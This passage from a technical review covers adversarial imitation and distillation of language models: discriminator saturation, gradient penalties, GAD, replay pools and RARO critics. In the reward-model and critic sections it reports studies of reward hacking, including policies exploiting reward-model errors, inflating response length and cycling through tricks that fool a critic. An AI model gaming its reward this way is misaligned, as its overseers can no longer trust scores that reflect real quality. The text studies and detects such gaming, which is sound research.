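The reward $p_\pi$ also flattens when the human response scores far higher than the policy's. If two policy responses score 8 and 4 below it, they receive rewards of 0.0003 and 0.018. Using $h_\pi$ as the reward would keep them 4 apart, and GRPO would cancel the constant shared by responses to the same prompt. TextGAIL also trained the policy on human sentences, which Wu and colleagues compare to adding a maximum-likelihood loss. The policy could learn from these sentences even when the discriminator's reward was uninformative,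 so TextGAIL's results depend partly on supervised training.

### Gradient penalties on embeddings

The standard gradient penalty uses mixtures of samples, but a mixture of "cat" and "dog" is not a word. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes how Gulrajani and colleagues avoided this problem in a character-level model. The discriminator received each real character as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each generated character as the generator's full set of probabilities. Any mixture of the two is still a valid set of probabilities. However, the discriminator could identify generated text from the fractional values alone. Sampling characters from the generator would remove that shortcut, but the discriminator would then receive mixed inputs only in the penalty.

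In a language model, the penalty can act on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. A program can average two embeddings even though no token corresponds to the result. Averaging two complete responses is harder because they usually differ in length. If one has 100 tokens and the other 400, the last 300 positions average real tokens with padding. Even responses of equal length may not line up. Adding "Yesterday" to the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one place, so the average combines unrelated words.

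Length also changes how strict the penalty is, just as the number of inputs did for the simulated robots. If the embeddings of two responses differ by 1 unit at every position, the responses are 10 units apart at 100 tokens and 20 units apart at 400. A slope limit of 1 lets $D$ on the policy's response fall to about 0.007 at 100 tokens and 0.00005 at 400. The discriminator could saturate on long responses while still giving useful scores to short ones.

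Peng and colleagues penalised the slope only at expert motion clips. Doing the same at expert responses would avoid mixing and work for texts of any length, but it would leave the slope between expert and policy responses unconstrained.

The penalty requires differentiating twice, which takes a lot of memory in a large transformer because the program must also store intermediate results from the backward pass. Some fast attention routines provide only first derivatives and would have to be replaced with slower ones. An approximation that needs less computation adds a small random vector to the embeddings and penalises the change in the logit. It takes one extra forward pass, but one random direction gives little information about the slope. For 400 tokens with 768 numbers each, the squared slope in a random direction averages about 1/307,000 of the squared gradient norm.

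There is little direct evidence for text. The character-level model is an early example, but unlike a policy trained with GRPO, its generator received gradients through the discriminator. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried a Wasserstein loss without success, also passing approximate gradients through the discrete choice of words. Their result is not evidence against adding a gradient penalty to an ordinary classifier. TextGAIL's ablation does not include a gradient penalty, so it is still unknown whether one would help a pretrained text discriminator.

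### Spectral normalisation and attention

Spectral normalisation bounds the slope of a simple network because each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. But attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

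A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the inputs be $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and let token $i$ give token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$, where $a$ is a fixed number that comes from the layer's weight matrices. If $x_i=0$, all the weights are equal and the output is the average of the inputs. The slope of the output with respect to $x_i$ at that point is

$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac1N$$

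With $a=1$ and inputs of −10, 0 and 10, the slope is about 67. With the same weights and inputs of −100, 0 and 100, it is about 6,667. Dividing the weight matrices by their largest singular values therefore cannot limit the slope for all inputs.

However, text discriminators never receive arbitrary inputs, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts. Kim and colleagues note that keeping the inputs within a bounded range restores a bound, but this bound depends on the range and may be far too loose to prevent saturation.

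Kim and colleagues also designed an alternative, L2 attention, whose weights depend on the distance between vectors. It has a proven bound, but the bound grows about fivefold when the length increases from 100 to 1,000 tokens. They tested L2 attention in a character-level language model, not in a discriminator. Because it requires changes to the attention formula and its weight matrices, a developer could not simply switch it on in an existing pretrained model.

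Applying spectral normalisation to every matrix of a pretrained model would damage what the model has learned. In the simple ReLU network discussed earlier, rescaling the layers divided every logit by the same number, but in attention it changes how much weight each token gets. For example, if a token gives two others attention scores of 8 and 0, their weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. If normalisation halves both matrices that produce the scores, the scores fall to 2 and 0 and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The damage could be serious, because TextGAIL's discriminator depended heavily on pretraining. When Wu and colleagues tested it on picking the sensible ending of a story, a task it had not trained on, it was right 79.1% of the time with pretraining and 51.2% without, which is close to chance.

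Normalising only the scoring head would be safer. This is the last layer, which turns the model's final hidden state $h$ into a logit $f = w\cdot h + b$. The largest singular value of a single row $w$ is its norm, so spectral normalisation sets $\|w\|=1$. A gradient penalty applied to $h$ would do almost the same thing, because the gradient of $f$ with respect to $h$ is $w$ everywhere. Both methods avoid the problem of unequal sequence lengths and add almost no computation.

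But neither would reliably prevent saturation. Many transformers apply layer normalisation just before the head. If this gives the 768 numbers in $h$ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, $h$ has length $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$. With $\|w\|=1$ and no bias, the logit can range from −27.7 to 27.7, and $D$ at the lower end is about $10^{-12}$. Limiting $\|w\|$ to 0.14 would keep the logit between about −4 and 4. The layers below could still learn to send every policy response to the same end of that range, giving them all the same reward. Freezing those layers would stop this, but the discriminator could then use only features that the pretrained model already represents.

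The ablations in SeqGAN, ScratchGAN and TextGAIL do not include spectral normalisation, either of the whole discriminator or of the head alone. The closest alternative they test is ScratchGAN's combination of dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation. Its success is consistent with Orsini and colleagues' finding that ordinary regularisers often do about as well as explicit slope limits, though ScratchGAN's discriminator was a small recurrent network without attention.

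### A bottleneck in a reward model

The bottleneck has been tested more thoroughly in language models, but for a different problem: reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have ranked, then train the policy to earn high scores from it. The reward model usually stays fixed during this second stage, and the policy may learn to exploit it, for instance by writing longer answers because the reward model scores them higher.

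Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, placed a variational bottleneck inside the reward model. An encoder turns each response into a noisy code $z$, as in Peng and colleagues' discriminator, and a small network $g$ computes the score from the code. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(z_w)-g(z_l)\big) + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}_w+\mathrm{KL}_l\big]$$

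where each response has its own KL term, of the same form as in Peng and colleagues' method, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and compression.

To measure reward hacking, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of a human to rank pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these rankings, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on the smaller models' scores. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the learned score kept rising late in training while the gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers had reversed 25% of the rankings.

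These results don't show that a bottleneck would prevent saturation in an adversarial discriminator. In the simulation, the preferred and rejected responses came from the same model, so the two groups overlapped heavily from the start. A discriminator compares responses from two sources, and one consistent difference may be enough to separate them.

The bottleneck would also discard different information in a discriminator than in a reward model. A reward model's labels reflect human preference, so information that doesn't help predict preference can reasonably be discarded. The discriminator is instead trained on labels that show whether an answer came from the expert or the policy. If only the expert ends its answers with a summary, the bottleneck could keep that information, like the gripper's colour in the robot example, and discard differences in quality among the policy's answers.

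Comparing responses in pairs also weakens a given information limit. In the earlier example of a one-dimensional code, the best classifier labeled 84% of single codes correctly. Given one code of each kind, it labels the pair correctly 92% of the time. A limit tuned for an ordinary discriminator would therefore need to be tighter for a Bradley-Terry one to keep accuracy the same.

InfoRM's codes also offer a way to detect reward hacking, because over-optimised responses tend to be outliers among them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far each response's code lies from those of the supervised model that RLHF started with. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the codes spread in each direction. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking were much further away than normal ones.

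This test would need changing for adversarial imitation. A policy that successfully imitates a better expert should move away from its starting point, so a large distance could mean progress. It would make more sense to also measure distance from the expert's held-out responses, and to investigate policy responses that earn high rewards despite being far from both the starting point and the expert's responses.

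### Smoothing a pairwise label

An ordinary text discriminator can use smoothed targets exactly as a robot or image discriminator does, with the drawbacks described earlier. In the Bradley-Terry loss, the label belongs to the pair. Let $\Delta = h_E-h_\pi$ be the expert response's lead over the policy response. Smoothing by $\epsilon$ changes the loss to

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

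Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\epsilon)$, which is zero at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$, training moves the discriminator's lead towards 2.2 instead of increasing it indefinitely. This limits the discriminator's confidence, but it can also erase differences between policy responses, as two-sided smoothing does in an ordinary discriminator. Suppose the expert's response scores 3 and two policy responses score −5 and −1, giving leads of 8 and 4. Training reduces both leads towards 2.2, so if the expert's score stays at 3, both policy scores move towards 0.8.

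Salimans and colleagues avoided this problem in image GANs by softening only the label for real images (one-sided smoothing). The Bradley-Terry loss has no equivalent, because a 90% probability that the expert's response is better means a 10% probability that the policy's is. One-sided smoothing would require a discriminator that scores each response separately.

The text-GAN ablations do not test label smoothing either, but Miao and colleagues ran a related experiment. In their simulation, reversing 25% of the rankings made an ordinary reward model less stable and worsened reward hacking. Smoothing by $\epsilon$ gives the same expected loss as randomly reversing a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels each time a pair appears. However, they reversed the labels once, before training, so the model could memorise particular errors, whereas smoothing treats every pair alike and introduces no false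 rankings to memorise.

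## Adversarial distillation of chat models

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. When a company sells only the teacher's text output, developers can't see its token probabilities, so they usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. This is behavioural cloning with another model as the expert. In the Microsoft Research paper *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a discriminator. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), resembles TextGAIL but uses students of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

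### How GAD works

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with one extra layer, which turns the hidden state at the last token into a score for the whole response. Training works as follows:

1. Collect one teacher response to each of 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots.
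2. Warm up both models for one epoch. The student trains on the teacher's responses by maximum likelihood, while the discriminator learns to score those responses above the student's.
3. For two more epochs, sample eight student responses to each prompt and update the student by GRPO, with each response's score as its reward.
4. After each student update, pair all eight responses with the teacher's response to the same prompt and update the discriminator with the Bradley-Terry loss.

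GAD's reward is the discriminator's raw score, so it does not flatten in the way TextGAIL's reward does. If GAD's rewards still go flat, the cause must be the discriminator itself.

To evaluate a student, Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own answer to each prompt and then rate both answers from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's share of the two ratings, in percent, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's answer gets an 8, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a rating of about 7.7 and a score of 50.8 to about 8.3. On 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored as follows:

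| Student | Before distillation | Supervised training | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Human raters also preferred GAD's responses in more than half of cases in almost every comparison. But the 7B student's average response length on the LMSYS prompts rose from 345 tokens to 414, although the teacher's was only 329. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so length may explain part of the gain. The extra length is also odd for an imitation method, because a discriminator could use it to identify the student and should then favour shorter answers.

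### Warm-up, loss and discriminator size

Three of GAD's ablations are relevant to saturation. The last column of this table is the average over three other test sets, with prompts from outside LMSYS.

| Student | Version | LMSYS | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
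| 7B | Supervised training only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 3B | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | Cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3B | Supervised training only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop without student warm-up to saturation, because the untrained student's responses differ so much from the teacher's that the discriminator can easily separate them early on. SeqGAN failed in a similar way after too little pretraining. *TAD* also skipped this kind of warm-up. Its student had trained on a different set of demonstrations so, as Zhu and Wang point out, it need not have resembled the teacher at the start.

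However, the 7B student without warm-up still improved from 48.7 to 49.7, more than supervised training achieved. On the other test sets, it was only 0.3 points behind full GAD. Skipping the warm-up also removes an epoch of direct training on the teacher's responses, and the student may have scored lower for that reason alone.

In this ablation, leaving out the discriminator's warm-up hurt the student more than using a discriminator that could separate the teacher's responses from the student's too easily. The student had already trained on the teacher's responses, but the discriminator began as an ordinary chat model with an untrained scoring layer. Chi and colleagues found that its feedback was too uninformative to improve the student much beyond its warm-up level.

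The result for the loss is harder to explain by saturation. An ideal discriminator would lead to the same GRPO update under either loss, as with TextGAIL's contrastive loss, so the one-point advantage must come from how real networks train. Chi and colleagues say the Bradley-Terry loss makes training more stable.

The 3B student's fall from 48.9 to 47.8 is consistent with saturation, since a larger discriminator should separate the two sources more easily. Simpler explanations also fit, such as the larger network memorising more of the teacher's responses or needing a different learning rate. Doubling the size of the 7B student's discriminator lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Chi and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator should be balanced, but they did not test a discriminator smaller than the student.

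These numbers are all final quality scores, so they don't measure how accurate the discriminator was or how widely its rewards varied within a group. In each experiment, Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length, which can exaggerate small differences.

### How often the rewards are flat

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B student with GAD for 1,500 steps and compared the standard deviation of each group's eight rewards with that of all the rewards at the same step. The group's standard deviation was less than 0.15 times the overall one in about 8.5% of groups, and less than 0.25 times in about 15%. The share of groups with nearly equal rewards hardly changed between the first, middle and last 500 steps, and most prompts in this run still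 produced a reasonable spread.

GRPO still gives these flat groups full-sized updates. If random error is equally large in every group, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.15 amplifies it almost seven times as much as dividing by 1.

Cui and colleagues also prove that the Bradley-Terry loss can favour flat groups, in which every student response gets the same score. For a fixed teacher score and a fixed mean student score, these groups have the lowest loss because the loss curve is convex. For example, if the teacher's response leads two student responses by 3 and 1, the average loss is about 0.18. If it leads both by 2, the mean student score is the same, but the loss falls to about 0.13.

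An ideal discriminator would still usually give different rewards to different responses, because the loss across all possible responses is lowest when each is scored by the log-ratio of the teacher's and student's probabilities. But GAD has only one teacher response per prompt. A discriminator that memorises those responses can reach a low loss without learning any difference between the student's attempts, and the convexity of the loss then favours scoring them all alike.

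The proposed fix adds a term to the discriminator's loss that penalises the squared distance between the eight sorted scores in each group and eight target values. The target values have the same mean as the group and are spaced like samples from a normal distribution with variance 1. A separate step enlarges the biggest differences before GRPO computes the advantages. With both changes, less than 2% of groups had a low spread, and each of those consisted of eight identical responses. Cui and colleagues report consistent gains on chat benchmarks.

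Like GAIL-VR's variance bonus, this penalty does not distinguish useful variation from arbitrary variation. It pushes the rewards toward the same spread whether the eight answers are equally good or very different in quality. The low number of flat groups therefore shows only that the penalty spread the rewards out. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the new reward differences were useful.

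### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues also tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. They fine-tuned a student for one epoch, froze it and trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. This did not happen over thousands of steps with GAD's continually updated discriminator.

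This set-up resembles the frozen-policy tests in which Diwan and colleagues' discriminator became perfect and its scores fell to zero. Here the rewards still changed the student dramatically, perhaps because GRPO rescales even small differences between them, but they pushed it in the wrong direction. The discriminator had been trained on few, if any, student responses of 1,300 tokens, so its training did little to determine their scores. Under GAD, such responses enter the discriminator's next batch as examples of the student's work, and it can learn to score them lower.

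### A discriminator that forgets

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest responses can also lose what it learned from earlier ones. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta AI tried to prevent this by keeping a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's response and a student response. Discriminator batches stay the same size, with half of each drawn from the pool and half from the current student. GRPO still updates the student only on fresh responses, unlike Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which also trains the policy on stored samples.

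Changing the student responses in the batch changes the reward the discriminator should learn. The ideal score is still a log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt, but Ma and colleagues prove that the ratio compares the teacher with whatever mix of student responses the discriminator trains on. GAD uses only the current student's responses, while the pool adds responses from recent students to form an equal mixture.

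Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score of A is then $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ above that of B. If recent students produced each kind half the time, an equal mixture of their responses and the current student's contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher but responds less to the student's latest change.

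GRPO would cancel this particular difference. With two A responses and six B responses in a group, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58 whatever the gap. The pool matters when it changes the order or relative spacing of at least three scores. Suppose the student used to give many false answers but now mostly refuses to answer:

| Response | Teacher | Current student | Recent students | Score, current only | Score, with pool |
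|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| False | 5% | 1% | 50% | 1.61 | −1.63 |
| Refusal | 5% | 59% | 10% | −2.47 | −1.93 |

Without the pool, false answers get the highest score because the current student gives them less often than the teacher does. This ranking is correct if the only aim is to match the teacher's frequencies, but a strong update could bring the old fault back. With the pool, the correct answer ranks first. A real discriminator may forget even more completely, since a batch of current responses might contain no false answers.

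The pool covers only about 16 steps of training, so it can prevent rapid swings but not the return of a fault that disappeared hundreds of steps earlier. Ma and colleagues also prove that the pool reduces the average error of the learned reward, but they assume that it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds, which has to be tested by experiment.

They trained a Qwen2.5-7B student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on GPT-5-Chat's responses, with three random seeds for each adversarial method. Three language models judged the results. These are averages over four test sets, again with 50 as parity with a reference answer:

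| Student | Judge | Before distillation | Supervised training | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

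The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, with gains for every student, judge and test set. The table also provides an independent test of GAD. GAD's lead over supervised training ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and judge, although these runs had only about half as many adversarial updates as the originals. A one-point difference under a single judge, like several in GAD's ablations, is therefore weak evidence.

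In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues also recorded, just before each of 748 updates, how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above a fresh student response. With ordinary GAD, this accuracy averaged 0.894 but fell below chance six times, to a low of 0.414. With the pool, it averaged 0.903 and fell below chance once, to 0.461.

These dips are the opposite of saturation. When accuracy is below 0.5, the discriminator scores the student's responses higher than the teacher's more often than not, so it has not kept up with changes in the student. The pool made the discriminator slightly more accurate on average, and the students improved. Methods that weaken a discriminator to avoid saturation would make the dips worse.

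Six dips in 748 updates are too few to explain much of the gain by themselves. The steadier accuracy between dips may matter more, but the measurements don't isolate its effect because each discriminator also faced a different student. Ma and colleagues therefore had the two final discriminators score the same responses to 128 held-out prompts. Their rankings of the responses to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80. The pool therefore changed some of the order that GRPO uses, but this doesn't prove that the change caused the improvement.

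An average accuracy near 0.9 also suggests that the discriminator was not close to separating the two kinds of sample perfectly after warm-up. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, choosing correctly between one sample of each kind 89% of the time corresponds to labelling single samples with about 81% accuracy. Accuracy alone can't rule out flat rewards, but these runs do not resemble *TAD*'s saturated first discriminator.

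### Replacing the discriminator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid adversarial training altogether in *SODA*, citing saturation and the resources needed to run a second large model. They sample one response per prompt from the student before any training and pair it with the teacher's. After a brief supervised warm-up, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the student to favour one response in a pair over the other. They report matching or beating GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons while training ten times as fast and using 27% less peak memory.

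This removes the discriminator, but the training signal could still fade. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the student strongly favours the teacher's response, and Chen and colleagues note that the fixed student responses are most informative early in training. Their result suggests that chat models may not need a continually updated discriminator, but it doesn't show that saturation limited GAD.

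Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, keep GRPO but replace the discriminator's score with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. For each prompt, the teacher model reads four of its own responses and eight from the student. It then writes between 4 and 12 yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight $w_k$ from 1 to 5. In a separate step, the same model checks each student response against the list without seeing the teacher's responses. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

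$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. In one mathematics example, the weights added up to 22. A partly correct answer met criteria worth 17 and earned 0.77, while a made-up derivation met criteria worth 5 and earned 0.23.

Hong and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B student with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with and without the student's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length before answering. The teacher scored 80.8%.

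| Training reward | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.2 | 70.4 |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5 | 70.7 |
| One overall score from the teacher | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Rubric | 65.0 | 75.4 |

They suggest that GAD did badly because the student started far from the teacher, so the discriminator soon saturated and could hardly tell the student's attempts apart. They call this explanation plausible but did not measure it. The thinking-mode results count somewhat against it, because the student started much closer to the teacher's level in that mode, yet GAD improved its score by only 0.2 points, while the rubric improved it by 5.0.

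Most of the rubric's lead over GAD also seems to come from having a strong model grade each new response, since a single overall score from the teacher did nearly as well. GAD needs only a fixed set of teacher responses, whereas both grading methods call the teacher throughout training. Rubrics can also produce flat rewards, because if all eight responses to a prompt meet the same criteria, they tie and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt.

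Results from Hong and colleagues suggest another reason why a discriminator may be a poor guide in mathematics. With an open model as the teacher, they tested how often different signals ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. On responses from rubric-trained students, the rubric succeeded 90% of the time and the teacher's average log-probability per token succeeded 35% of the time. On the original student's responses, the figures were 86% and 66%. An ideal discriminator's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so it depends partly on a signal that can favour wrong answers. The comparison did not include GAD's discriminator, but if its score has the same weakness, preventing saturation would not be enough to make it reward correct reasoning.

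## Learning to reason from expert answers

A text discriminator usually scores a response in a single pass, which may be too little computation to check a difficult calculation. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and Provilkov (2025) used a critic that reasons in words before giving a verdict. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), trains one language model both as a policy that answers questions and as a critic that compares those answers with an expert's. They designed it for tasks that have many expert answers but no program that can check whether an answer is correct (a verifier).

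### From expert answers to a reward

The demonstrations in this setting contain questions and answers, but not the reasoning that connects them. To train a reasoning model on them by maximum likelihood, a program would need the total probability of reaching answer $a$ to question $q$ through every possible chain of reasoning $z$:

$$\pi(a|q) = \sum_z \pi(z,a|q)$$

There are far too many chains to add up, so Cai and Provilkov use inverse reinforcement learning instead. They consider a policy that maximises a reward $r(a,q)$ but pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a fixed reference model. The best such policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$. Under that policy, the gradient of the expert answers' log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters $\phi$ is

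$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla_\phi r]\Big)$$

Training should therefore raise the reward of expert answers and lower the reward of the policy's answers.

In the first version of the method, the critic read one answer, reasoned about it and labelled it "expert" or "policy". The policy earned 1 for the label "expert" and −1 for "policy". The critic earned 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one.

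A critic rewarded for correct labels gets the most right by always choosing the more likely source. An ideal critic would therefore give −1 both to an answer with $D=0.01$ and to one with $D=0.4$, which is a much coarser signal than the probability GAIL's discriminator outputs. A real critic's labels vary from one chain of reasoning to the next, so their average may still differ between the two answers.

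### Comparing two answers, with ties

In the final version, the critic sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. It names one of them or declares a tie, and the rewards are

$$R_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{names the expert's}] + \tau_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}], \qquad R_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{names the policy's}] + \tau_{\text{pol}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

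where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. GAD's Bradley-Terry discriminator also learns from pairs, but it gives each response a continuous score instead of one of three verdicts.

For mathematics, Cai and Provilkov set $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ to 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ to 0.6. If the critic has an 80% chance of correctly identifying the expert's answer, it earns 0.8 on average by choosing one. If the chance is only 52%, it earns more by declaring a tie, which gives 0.55.

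The mathematics critic receives only the final answers, so it can't identify the policy by the style of its reasoning. It is prompted to pick the correct answer. When the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic should declare a tie. When the policy's answer is wrong and the critic detects the error, it should pick the expert's. If the expert is always right, an ideal critic therefore gives the policy a reward of 0.6 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This ranks answers as a verifier would, so the reward remains useful even when the critic is as good as possible at its task.

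### When every sample earns zero

The safeguard depends on the two answers sometimes being equivalent. In poetry they almost never are. If the critic always identifies the human poem, every poem by the policy gets a reward of zero, so the group's advantages are all zero too.

Even an imperfect critic can often give every sample in a group zero reward. Suppose each of the policy's samples independently has a 2% chance of fooling the critic, and the critic never outputs a tie. The chance that all eight samples in a group earn zero is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so about 85% of groups give no signal. With groups of 16, which RARO uses, the share is still about 72%.

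The remaining groups may not be very informative either. If one sample in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and the others get −0.125, because RARO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The update is useful if the successful answer was better than the rest, but it is noise if the critic made a random mistake.

Ties make the rewards vary more. If the critic also labels 20% of samples as ties, the share of groups of eight in which every reward is zero falls from 85% to about 14%. But if the critic labels every sample as a tie, they all get a reward of 0.6 and the advantages are zero again.

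### When the critic can only guess

A critic that reads one answer at a time fails in a different way once the policy matches the expert. The policy and the expert then produce each answer equally often, so the critic can only guess which one wrote it. GAIL's ideal discriminator would give a constant reward in this case, but RARO's first critic had to pick a label. Equally good answers would therefore earn 1 or −1 at random, and GRPO would make some of them more likely and others less likely.

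Cai and Provilkov say that these noisy rewards made training unstable in their early experiments. Their second reason is that a critic with no reference answer has a harder task as the policy improves. The second reason probably matters more in mathematics, because their smallest policy still got more than half of its test problems wrong at the end of training and so was far from matching the expert overall. Guessing could still have been a problem on questions that the policy always got right.

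Even when a critic compares two answers, it must guess between identical ones if it has no tie option, so the policy's correct answer earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Allowing ties gives that answer a reward of 0.6 every time. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, their rewards are then equal and the policy does not change, which is the right outcome.

### What happened when parts were removed

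Cai and Provilkov removed one part of RARO at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 635 other problems.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | The critic settled at about 70% ties after some 150 steps |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | |
| No tie option | 38.6% | |
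| No pairwise comparison | 36.9% | The policy's rewards varied much more |
| No critic reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No replay | 35.4% | The critic's reward oscillated severely after about 300 steps |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test problems, not counting variation between training runs. Removing replay lowers accuracy by about two standard errors of the difference, as does removing critic reasoning. Removing ties lowers it by only about one, so the evidence that ties matter is weak. Varying $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ between 0.52 and 0.60, or $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ between 0.2 and 0.6, changed validation accuracy by less than 2 points.

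The formula for the critic's reward explains why the critic collapsed when it could not reason. A critic that cannot check the answers receives 0.5 on average by guessing and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it should always declare a tie. The policy then receives 0.6 for every answer. Its reward has vanished as completely as it would under a saturated discriminator, which separates expert answers from the policy's too easily, but here the cause is that the critic cannot tell them apart. Making this critic smoother or less confident would therefore not help. The policy still ended above the untrained model's 29.6%, perhaps because it improved before the collapse.

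Cai and Provilkov saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. They use replay to keep the critic from forgetting these tricks, drawing half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all the policy's past answers and half from its current answers. The policy itself trains only on fresh samples, as it does with the much shorter-lived pool that Ma and colleagues use for chat models.

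The full method's high rate of ties may be a weakness. The tie rate is 70%, while the policy solves only 41% of test problems. The policy may solve more of its training problems, but the critic probably also labels many wrong answers as ties, giving them the same 0.6 reward as correct ones.

RARO uses one model as both policy and critic, so each update combines a policy loss and a critic loss. On DeepMath, the critic's loss has eight times the weight of the policy's. Sharing one model saves memory, and Cai and Provilkov suggest that it may also help the two roles generalise. The run with separate models scored 1.9 points lower, but this difference is too small to confirm that benefit.

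### Results with and without a verifier

Besides DeepMath, Cai and Provilkov tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on writing poems to a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for Countdown, and human poets wrote the expert poems. The poetry row of the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the human one. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

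| Task | Parameters | Untrained | Supervised training | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
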